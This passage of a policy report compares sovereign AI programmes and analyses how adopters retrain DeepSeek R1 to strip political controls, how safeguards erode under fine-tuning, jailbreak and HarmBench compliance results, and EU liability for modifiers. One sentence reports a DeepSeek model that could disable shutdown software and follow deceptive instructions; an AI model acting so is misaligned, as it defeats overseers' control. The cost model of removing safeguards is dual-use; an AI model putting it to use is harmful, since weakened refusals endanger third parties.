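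The three remaining teams are competing for two places, which the ministry will award in February 2027. The ministry has decided that the contest can't produce a frontier model. It plans to start a separate programme for an independent Korean model in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money that companies must match. About 83 percent of the public money would go on American chips. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the other 800 billion is for training data.

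According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu hopes the new programme will produce a model comparable to China's best open ones, and considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. Lee Seong-yeob, who had found the Naver ruling predictable, now doubts that the original contest is worth continuing. He told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that Korean companies and agencies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the contest's winners. The same reasoning could lead them to choose a Chinese open model today.

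### K2 Think and its change of base

The UAE's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) practised on a foreign base model before relying on its own. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. *K2-Think* (2025) explains that a 32-billion-parameter model was small enough for quick experiments, and that Alibaba hadn't trained this one for reasoning, so the university could attribute any improvement to its own methods. It planned to use those methods later on its in-house models.

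The in-house base model, K2-V2, followed in December. MBZUAI trained it from scratch as a starting point for reasoning models. In the university's own tests, reported in *K2-V2* (2025), it beats Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba first released that April. In January 2026, MBZUAI reportedly released K2 Think V2, which is built on K2-V2 instead of Qwen.

Replacing Qwen removed the Chinese weights but not the need for American hardware. MBZUAI launched the first K2 Think on a service that runs on chips from Cerebras, a Californian company. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud also relies on American hardware. CNAS's index lists it as a $3.54 billion project that Oracle operates with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

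The university also released K2-V2's complete training data and training history, so outsiders can check how much of the text came from foreign models. They can't check this for A.X K1 from SK Telecom's description. Another country with enough chips could also repeat K2-V2's training run, as with OLMo 2.

### Apertus and the Ticino translation test

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Switzerland's Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). About 40 percent of the text was not in English. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer, so no cloud company could have interrupted the training.

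The larger model took more computation than A.X K1, although it has far fewer parameters, because it uses all of them for every token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

- Apertus 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- A.X K1: 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The developers published the model's weights, code and intermediate versions, and the scripts that prepare the data. They used only openly available text, and removed material from websites that had since opted out of AI training. A Swiss agency can therefore find out what its model was trained on, which it can't do with Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

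The best evidence that Apertus is useful to a government comes from the canton of Ticino. CNAS reports that the canton fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, the smaller of the Llama 4 models. Translating these documents is one task that doesn't need a frontier model.

The Ticino case is weaker evidence for training from scratch. Ticino tuned Apertus for the job, and CNAS doesn't mention any similar tuning of Llama, so the canton's own work may explain the whole difference between the two models. Confidentiality didn't require a Swiss model either, since the canton could have run any open-weight model on its own servers. A fair test would be to tune Apertus, Llama and a Mistral model on the same documents and compare the results.

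### Cost against capability

The cost of A.X K1's main run can be roughly estimated. If SK Telecom had used all 1,536 chips from the first day, the total would be:

1,536 chips × 73 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours

At the $8.33 per chip-hour used earlier for SEA-LION, that comes to about $22 million. The ministry expects to spend a similar amount, 40 billion won (about $30 million), to rent around 1,000 newer chips for each team for six months. By comparison, AI Singapore's final runs to adapt a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron cost about $72,000, roughly 1/300 of the estimate for A.X K1. None of these figures includes failed runs, data or salaries.

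A country that adapts a foreign open model also usually gets a better model than one that trains its own. If Korea's new programme succeeds, the country will have spent $3.5 billion of public money and a similar private sum on a model comparable to the best Chinese open models, which a ministry in Thailand can download for free. By then the Chinese models will probably have improved. CNAS concludes that all the sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

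In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the choice for governments without recommending a single answer. In their account, training from scratch gives a state the most control over its data and the model's values, but can be prohibitively expensive. Tuning an open model costs far less and still leaves the government in full control of the adapted weights. Some of them worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, so the group has experience with both approaches.

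That control ends with the adapted weights. The best argument for building is that a state with its own data, recipe and staff can train a successor when nobody abroad will supply one. Its value depends on how long such a cut-off lasts. On the day foreign developers stop publishing, the best open model that a ministry has already saved is still better than the domestic one. The domestic model overtakes it only after

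years = gap in points ÷ points the domestic team gains each year

If the domestic model is 14 points behind the saved copy of the foreign model on Epoch AI's scale, the domestic team would need a year to catch up at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, or two years at half that pace. During a suspension as short as Washington's in June, a saved foreign model would have been more useful than a national training programme.

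The calculation also assumes that the team can still get chips. Training a model from scratch takes many more chips than adapting one. A.X K1 used 1,536, while AI Singapore's Nemotron project used 112 at its busiest stage. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to a country, a team there would lose the model-building ability it had paid for. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

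The risk differs among the three countries. The AI diffusion rule that the US government issued in January 2025, and later dropped, would have exempted South Korea from limits on chip imports but imposed them on Switzerland and the UAE. Korea is also developing its own chips. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that Upstage won credit in the August round for working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. But FuriosaAI's chips are mainly for running finished models, so they can't yet replace Nvidia's in a large training run.

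Training a model from scratch therefore protects a country well against one event, a long halt in the release of foreign weights while chips remain on sale. This is plausible because Washington wants its allies to buy American chips and could restrict weights without restricting hardware. But few countries need to train a full-scale model to prepare for it. A smaller state could adapt foreign models for daily use and keep a team that has practised with the published Apertus or K2-V2 recipe on a small scale. It would then have far less to learn if it ever had to train a large model.

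### The safeguards each developer published

A team that trains a model from random weights inherits no refusal behavior and has to build every safeguard itself. The three developers differ widely in how much they have published about this work.

*A.X K1 Technical Report* describes no safety training. SK Telecom's post-training examples cover mathematics, code, science, instruction-following, tool use and general requests, and none of its seven categories of tests concerns safety. The company may have done unpublished safety work. The model may also have learned some caution from answers written by other open models, whose developers had usually trained them to refuse dangerous requests. Money Today reports that SK Telecom has already supplied A.X K1 for defence use, where a buyer would want evidence that the model is safe.

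The Korean contest gives teams little reason to do more about safety. Safety is one of seven subjects in the national agency's tests, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The tests are worth 15 of the 100 points, so if the subjects count equally, safety is worth about 2. The experts praised LG for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, but a team looking for extra points would do better to please the users, who award 25 points.

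MBZUAI published safety results for the first K2 Think, which did worst on cybersecurity and data protection. A model built on K2-V2 has entirely different weights, so those results don't apply to it and it needs its own tests.

The Apertus team started earlier, by filtering toxic text and personal information out of the pretraining data. In post-training it used a written charter of Swiss values to guide the model's answers on contested questions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues document these choices publicly, so a canton can judge whether they suit its purposes. But toxic text mostly means insults and hatred, so removing it does little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

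## DeepSeek R1: which built-in limits adopters removed and which they added

Teams that build on a foreign model, unlike the Korean, Emirati and Swiss teams, start with the limits its developer trained into it. Some are safeguards, and others are political content controls, which make a model avoid or slant subjects that a government considers sensitive. Both kinds are in the same weights and can produce the same refusal, so it isn't obvious that an adopter can remove one and keep the other.

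The best public test involves DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Two American companies retrained it within three months. Perplexity trained its version, *R1 1776*, to answer the political questions that R1 avoided. Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 to do the same, and also to refuse harmful requests more often.

### Why R1 avoided some subjects

DeepSeek offers R1 to the Chinese public, so it must follow China's rules on generative AI. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a China Media Project report funded by a Swedish government agency, describes these rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued interim measures in 2023 that require models to respect "core socialist values" and not harm the image of the state. Before launch, a developer must file its test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords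 with the CAC.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't bind a ministry in Bangkok that runs R1 on its own servers. But DeepSeek published the weights with the political training already in them. Its website adds further screening, which isn't included in the downloaded weights.

Chinese regulators use "safety" for both kinds of limit but emphasize politics. In May 2025 a standards committee under the CAC published 31 criteria for a model's answers. The sample test questions that Colville and colleagues attribute to the committee cover Taiwan's democracy, cross-border protests and controversial art. Only one mentions biological weapons, and it is about how to accuse a country of developing them without evidence. Chinese developers almost certainly run other tests as well, but a foreign adopter can learn little from CAC approval about whether a model would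 help someone make a weapon.

DeepSeek seems to have added most of R1's political controls late in training. Colville and colleagues found almost none in R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base without the later stages. An adopter could therefore realistically try to remove the controls, because it can repeat late-stage training but not the original pretraining.

The MIT licence allowed the change because it has no use policy. Llama's terms bar users from removing "safety measures", and lawyers could argue about whether a political control is one. That question does not arise with R1, but its licence also allows adopters to remove the safeguards.

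### Perplexity's and Microsoft's retraining

Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on answers to such prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company did not disclose where the answers came from. Their source matters to adopters because whoever wrote them decided what counts as a factual answer about Taiwan.

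Perplexity tested the modified model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and other language models as judges. It reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

Microsoft used about 460,000 examples. It developed about 350,000 of them itself, in multiple languages, on topics where people had reported bias in R1. The other 110,000 came from Tulu 3, a public training set, and were examples of how a model should handle unsafe requests. R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. Neither company needed an especially large dataset compared with AI Singapore, which used 16.8 million question-and-answer pairs for SEA-LION v3.

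Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports scores for all three models, including results on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about blocked topics. This is the closest thing to an independent multilingual retest of R1 1776, though Microsoft is a rival and chose the questions.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
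| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

Perplexity's main claim held up well in a test it hadn't designed. Its answers scored lower than Microsoft's for relevance, but Microsoft also devised the scale.

The scores fit less well with Perplexity's statement that the retraining had no impact on core reasoning. R1 1776 did as well as R1 on mathematics in English but scored more than 8 points lower in Chinese. Perplexity's own tests evidently didn't detect this drop, and its cause isn't known. A government that retrained a model this way would need to check for similar damage in its own language, including on non-political subjects.

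### What happened to the safeguards

Microsoft also gave the three models 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, and reported how often each model did what the prompt asked. Its percentages convert exactly into numbers of requests:

| Subject | Requests | R1 complied | R1 1776 complied | MAI-DS-R1 complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological threats | 42 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
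| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harassment and other harmful content | 39 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 63 | 21 |
| Total | 320 | 141 | 154 | 67 |

R1 1776 complied with 13 more requests than R1, but this is weak evidence that Perplexity broadly damaged the safeguards while removing the political controls. Eight of the 13 concerned misinformation, the category closest to politics, and a model trained to discuss contested political subjects may also be more willing to write a misleading article about them. Excluding misinformation and copyright requests, R1 complied with 54 of the remaining 186 and R1 1776 with 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

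Perplexity therefore seems to have removed the political controls and left the safeguards about as strong as before. But R1's safeguards were already weak, since it complied with 29 percent of those 186 requests before the retraining. The same retraining might do more damage to the safeguards of a model that refuses nearly all of those requests.

Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 complied with less than half as many requests as R1. However, 39 of the 74 requests it newly declined were about copyright, such as reproducing protected text. Refusing those protects publishers but has little to do with preventing serious harm. On the other 186 requests, compliance still improved greatly, falling from 54 to 29. The sharpest drop was for illegal activities, from 10 requests to 1, but MAI-DS-R1 still complied with 20 of the 52 requests about cybercrime.

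An adopter can thus reject one of the upstream developer's rules and strengthen another in the same retraining. Anyone who downloads MAI-DS-R1 can retrain it to remove Microsoft's additions, just as adopters can remove DeepSeek's controls. Microsoft advises users to add content filters and monitoring, and it applies such filters by default on its own cloud.

R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning can contain material that the answer leaves out. Microsoft found harmful content in R1's reasoning for 39 percent of HarmBench requests and in MAI-DS-R1's for 13 percent. Chinese testers have worried about politically sensitive material in the reasoning. CAICT, a state research institute, and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched sensitive categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.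 A ministry that shows users a model's reasoning should test that reasoning separately from the answers.

### Slant that a refusal test misses

A model can answer every question about China and still slant the answers, which a test that counts refusals would not detect. Colville and colleagues distinguish "hard propaganda", a short statement of the government's line, from "soft propaganda", an ordinary-looking answer that plays down criticism. For example, an older Qwen model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but when they asked about China's international reputation, it confined the criticisms to one heading and surrounded them with Beijing's replies.

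Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of slant toward the Chinese official line. No attempt to retrain or "de-censor" a Chinese model had removed the slant entirely. Some retrained models returned to the official line when a sensitive question contained a typing error. Colville and colleagues also cite studies in which a retrained model became censored again after compression. Countries with little computing power are the most likely to run a compressed copy, so they need to test that copy as well as the original.

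This qualitative study shows that a score of 99 percent on blocked topics can't establish that a model is neutral. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda, because the researchers asked doubtful questions three times and judged for themselves what counted as propaganda.

R1's censorship also varies with the language of the prompt. *R1dacted* (2025) translated English prompts that R1 had censored. R1 censored more than 99 percent of them in Chinese, fewer in Korean and the fewest in Farsi. The study also covered the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. The Qwen-based models censored between 26 and 30 percent of the prompts, and the two Llama-based models censored 25 and 15 percent.

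The Llama results are more surprising because Meta trained the original weights. The Llama models presumably acquired R1's political controls from the R1-generated text used to train them. An adopter that chooses an American base model to avoid Chinese political controls could therefore still introduce some by training it on a Chinese model's output. MAI-DS-R1 carries a similar risk because R1 generated the answers in its training data, though Microsoft's results show that this did not bring back the refusals.

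### Government tests of DeepSeek's models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published test results for DeepSeek's R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. The three models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in the comparison.

The rates behind that ratio were fairly low. V3.1 matched the government's talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

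In December 2025 CAISI used a larger set of questions, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. R1-0528's answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the talking points, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese but 7 percent in English, and showed very little slant in Spanish or Arabic. A programme in Chile might therefore have much less slant to remove than one that serves Chinese speakers in Singapore.

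The gap in safeguards was far wider. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. R1-0528 was the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models. For an adopter that works mainly in English, the weak safeguards were a bigger problem than the political slant, and Perplexity's retraining did not address them.

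CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants other countries to buy American AI, and the commerce secretary announced these results with the words "American AI dominates". The choice of tests could have favoured American models, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 86 percentage points. Colville and colleagues also found DeepSeek's models easy to misuse.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek's newer models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, included V4 as a comparison. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. V4 therefore still appears to have weaker biological safeguards than its American competitors. Neither report covers political slant, so CAISI's latest published figures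 on DeepSeek's political controls date from 2025.

A base model with strong safeguards would protect a government's own service against members of the public who misuse it through prompts. According to the July assessment, those safeguards do not protect against people who host the same weights themselves.

In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Both behaviors are risks for a ministry that lets an AI agent act on its systems, and neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reported testing for them in 2025.

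DeepSeek has also begun to pay for outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Adopters of future DeepSeek models would benefit if such assessments became routine, since few national programmes can run the tests themselves.

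### State-backed projects on Chinese models

No government or nationally funded project appears to have published its own version of R1 with the political controls removed. Computing power alone doesn't explain this. At 16 bytes per parameter, conventional training of R1's 671 billion parameters needs

671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 TB, or at least 77 H200 chips

which is within reach of the 96-chip cluster planned at Chile's University of Tarapacá. A state would also need people who know which subjects Beijing restricts and can recognise a slanted answer in the national language.

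The state-backed projects that Colville and colleagues examined kept at least some of the slant. Japan's economy ministry gave 100 million yen ($647,000) to Abeja, a company that builds on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked Abeja's model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answers included Chinese government denials alongside the allegations, and one explicitly favored Beijing's official position. The researchers also tested a Singaporean government-backed model built on Qwen3, a description that fits SEA-LION, and found propaganda in some languages but not in others.

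Malaysia's NurAI has both inherited and added limits. Zetrix AI, which runs the country's e-government services, built it on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's engineers and designed it to follow Islamic law. In Malay, NurAI gave only positive points about China's international reputation. A restriction added by Zetrix AI appeared when a user asked how to protect their rights as an LGBT person, and NurAI answered that Islamic teaching does not permit this.

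An adopter that can remove a foreign government's political controls from a model can also add its own. A university in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may have done this with a model, probably K2 Think, that it built on Qwen2.5. The model's English answer gave the facts about reported abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, but its Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable. The difference could also come from Arabic training text that was more favourable to the government.

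A ministry could download one of the American versions instead of doing the retraining, but it would then depend on a second company for updates. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* shows no provider hosting Microsoft's version since December 2025, and neither company appears to have repeated the work on DeepSeek V4. Microsoft has since released its own reasoning model, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes training that treats both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects. A ministry that wants the same balance in a newer DeepSeek model will probably have to do the training itself.

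## When dependence leads an adopter to keep or remove safeguards

A national programme that retrains a foreign model can keep the developer's safeguards, remove them, or replace them with its own. It can also lose them by accident while training the model on a new language. Dependence on the developer may affect what the programme deliberately chooses, but not a loss it hasn't noticed.

### Losing safeguards through local training

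Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to attack after training on school mathematics, film reviews or programming.

The most relevant evidence for national programmes comes from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used a language model to help write 1,000 everyday questions and answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated the set into eight languages. They then trained six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each version and gave them 440 harmful requests in both English and the training language. Counting repeat runs, they tested 357 models. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with the English requests.

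| Model | Before training | After English training | After Portuguese training | After Hindi training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Qwen's lower figures are probably a sign of damage, because the model also began refusing more harmless requests.

A larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, shows why the language of the test matters. When tested with English requests, it answered much as before after training in English and generally refused more after training in other languages. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. A Brazilian ministry that tested only in English would have concluded that the safeguards had survived. A general-knowledge test wouldn't have revealed the problem either,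 because changes in safety weren't consistently related to changes in ability across the models.

These models are far smaller than most national ones, and Hawkins and colleagues trained them with fairly aggressive settings. Gentler settings still raised the small Gemma's compliance from 30 percent to between 37 and 45 percent. But *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found that low-cost fine-tuning could preserve, weaken or improve safety, and that only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that small changes in the training set-up can also change the test results noticeably, so one reassuring run isn't enough to show that a model is still safe.

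Part of the risk depends on how the upstream developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that refusals with fixed wording faded fastest under later training, while refusals lasted longest when the model had learned to explain why a request was harmful. An adopter usually can't see which method the developer used, so it has to test how well the refusals hold up under further training.

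An adopter can also reduce the loss of safeguards that fine-tuning causes. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this loss as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help a model keep old skills while learning new ones. *SafeTune* (2026) offers software for measuring and repairing the damage, intended for the developer who did the fine-tuning. Its practical advice is based only on damage its own authors produced, and it is unclear whether the repairs survive another round of training.

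Safety training in English may not restore a model's safeguards in a national language. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to restore a model's general behaviour after teaching it Wolof, a West African language, by training it on 233,804 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs covered several subjects, including safety. About 98 percent were in English and none was in Wolof, so this training could have improved refusals in English without improving them in Wolof.

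An adopter that starts from somebody else's fine-tuned model has an even harder job, because it often lacks the training records. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) studies published fine-tuned models, nine built from one Llama model and five from one Qwen model. Some had lost safeguards by accident, while others had them removed deliberately. An organisation that downloads one must decide whether to deploy it, block it or try to patch it. Users of SEA-LION are in a similar position, since most of its model cards tell them to do their own safety training.

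### A simple model of the choice

The following model illustrates how dependence could affect a deliberate decision. The numbers are invented. An adopter gains from removing safeguards if

m > r + p(1 − q)s + h

where

- m is the cost of the unsuitable refusals that removal would end;
- r is the cost of removal, including tests;
- s is the value of continued support from the upstream developer;
- p is the chance that removal forfeits that support;
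- q is the chance that the support ends anyway;
- h is the harm and liability that the adopter itself would bear.

Suppose that m = 10, r = 2, s = 20, p = 0.3 and h = 4. If the adopter is sure that support will otherwise continue, q is 0 and removal costs

2 + 0.3 × 1 × 20 + 4 = 12

which is more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the safeguards. If it thinks support is as likely to end as not, q is 0.5 and removal costs

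2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 9

and removal wins. The two sides are equal when q is one-third. Support that an adopter values and expects to continue therefore encourages it to comply with the developer's wishes, while an expected withdrawal weakens that incentive.

The calculation assumes that the adopter must decide now, but the adopter can also wait. With q at 0.5, removing the safeguards now is worth 10 − 9 = 1. If the adopter waits and support ends, removal is worth 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. If support continues, the adopter keeps the safeguards and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.5 × 4 = 2, minus whatever the adopter loses to unsuitable refusals in the meantime. If losses and harms build up evenly, waiting is better as long as the adopter learns the outcome within the first third of the period. Fear that support will be withdrawn should therefore lead to fewer removals than an actual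 withdrawal.

Replacing the safeguards costs more than removing them, because the adopter has to build and test a substitute, but it reduces the harm. Suppose replacement raises r to 4, lowers h to 1 and ends the same unsuitable refusals that removal would. The developer might respond as it would to removal, or it might accept the replacement and continue its support, in which case p is 0.

| Choice, each worth 10 to the adopter | Cost when q = 0 | Cost when q = 0.5 |
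|---|---|---|
| Remove | 12 | 9 |
| Replace, if the developer objects as it would to removal | 11 | 8 |
| Replace, if the developer accepts it | 5 | 5 |

If the developer accepts replacement safeguards, replacing the originals is the adopter's best choice, whatever it expects about future support. But the adopter has little reason to build a substitute if the developer punishes every change equally.

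The model also leaves out harm abroad. If a national model without safeguards helps someone attack a hospital in another country, the adopter may bear only a small part of the damage. Suppose the total expected harm is 40 and the adopter bears 4 of it. If q is 0.5, removing the safeguards benefits the adopter by 1 and harms everyone else by 36.

Governments seem to give such harm little weight. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that large cross-border risks have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty. After the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, most of the international reaction concerned American control, although the episode also drew attention to dangerous capabilities. In the model's terms, the order raised q for many governments but did little to raise h.

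### How much unsuitable refusals cost

The benefit of removal, m, varies between model families. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured needless refusals on ToxiGen, a test of statements about minority groups. The rate was 6.6 percent for Llama 2 7B and 8.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, and both almost never produced unsafe text. Refusal behavior differed more between families than between generations of one family. Falcon and Jais, both from the United Arab Emirates, also refused readily, so a domestic model doesn't necessarily produce fewer needless refusals.

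A ministry that finds its model too cautious could switch to a different base model at its next upgrade instead of removing the current model's safeguards. If its main complaint is that the model avoids political topics, it can try to remove only that behavior, as Perplexity largely did with R1.

### Whether developers tie support to safeguards

The model's main result depends on p, the chance that removing safeguards forfeits support. If p is 0, removal costs 6 in the example whatever q is, so expectations about future support make no difference.

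For published weights, p is close to 0, because a developer that posts its next model for everyone can't easily keep it from one government that misused the last one. DeepSeek kept publishing models after two American companies publicly retrained R1, though the companies had mainly removed its political controls. No developer is known to have cut off a national programme for removing safeguards.

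A licence can instead put at risk the copy an adopter already holds. Llama's terms and the older Gemma terms forbid tampering with safety measures, but the licences of NVIDIA, whose models SEA-LION now uses, show most clearly how such a condition can change. The conditions for use in NVIDIA's June 2024 open-model licence had no rule about guardrails (NVIDIA, 2024). By April 2025, NVIDIA had added one that automatically ended the rights of anyone who bypassed a guardrail or reduced its effectiveness. NVIDIA (2025) softened the rule that October, so that such users lose their rights only if they fail to provide "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The licence NVIDIA (2026) released in April 2026 is irrevocable and has no guardrail rule, though it still ends if the user brings certain lawsuits.

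The October 2025 wording gives adopters a reason to replace safeguards, in line with the model's recommendation. But unlike Meta's rule, it isn't limited to intentional acts, so a team that weakened a model's refusals while teaching it Khmer might lose its rights without knowing it had weakened them. It is also debatable whether refusals trained into the weights count as a "guardrail". An adopter should check which of these licences came with its model.

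Developers have much more control over services they provide directly than over models that adopters download. NVIDIA can close a customer's account on its hosted service for bypassing safety controls, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Alibaba could likewise stop sending engineers to help AI Singapore, or refuse to sell a government a private copy of a closed model. An adopter that relies on such help has much more reason to respect the developer's wishes than one that only downloads public files.

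### Safety fixes for a held copy

An adopter that freezes its copy of a model misses later safety fixes. *The International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, says there is no way to "ensure that all existing copies receive safety updates". To get a fix, the adopter has to make its own or repeat its post-training on the developer's next weights.

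These fixes are part of s, but they may have little influence on the decision. An adopter that stays on an old version misses them even if it has kept every safeguard, and an adopter that has deliberately removed a model's refusals has no use for improvements to those refusals. The fixes matter most to programmes that keep the developer's safeguards and upgrade often, which are already the least likely to remove safeguards.

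### Modifier liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act can make an adopter responsible for a model it has changed, but the threshold is very high. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2025) took the view that a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

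Hardly any national adaptation comes close. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added about 500 billion, or 3.6 percent. For Qwen3.8-Max, assuming Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the threshold would be

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

which is more than the Swiss team needed to train the larger Apertus from scratch.

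If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, fixed limits apply to the computation used to modify it. For an ordinary model, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². AI Singapore used about 8.1 × 10²² operations in its work on Gemma 3, so it would have crossed this limit if Google had kept its figures secret. Adopters can therefore face a stricter test when a developer doesn't disclose its figures.

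Crossing the threshold also wouldn't usually require an adopter to restore refusals. The provider of an ordinary model has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations in training, must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission has enforced these obligations since August 2026, but that its guidelines don't bind the courts.

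The computing test is poorly suited to the removal of safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises research in which removing them cost a few hundred dollars in computing. It also notes that a developer's safety evaluation covers only the version it tested, and nobody has to evaluate derivatives before people use them. Hawkins and colleagues found large changes after training on only 1,000 examples. They also found that training in English usually changed the models' internal workings most but often changed their refusals least, so the size of a modification is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

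Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the computing threshold with a structured check of the modification's consequences. Under their test, an adopter that disabled a model's refusals by changing its weights would typically become a provider, however little computation it used. They also argue that an organisation that puts its own name or trademark on somebody else's model should count as the provider, though it could avoid this by using an invented name, such as "UnicornGPT". Courts have not adopted either proposal, but the Commission's guidelines leave some room for the first because they treat the computing figure as only an indication. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has also studied how to measure changes in a model's behaviour after modification.

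Other rules depend on how the adopter uses the model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, though the duties this brings won't apply before December 2027. Hacker and Holweg add that an organisation becomes a provider if it puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, even without retraining it. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This ban isn't limited to apps built for the purpose, as Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes, so adopters have a clear legal reason to keep the relevant safeguards.

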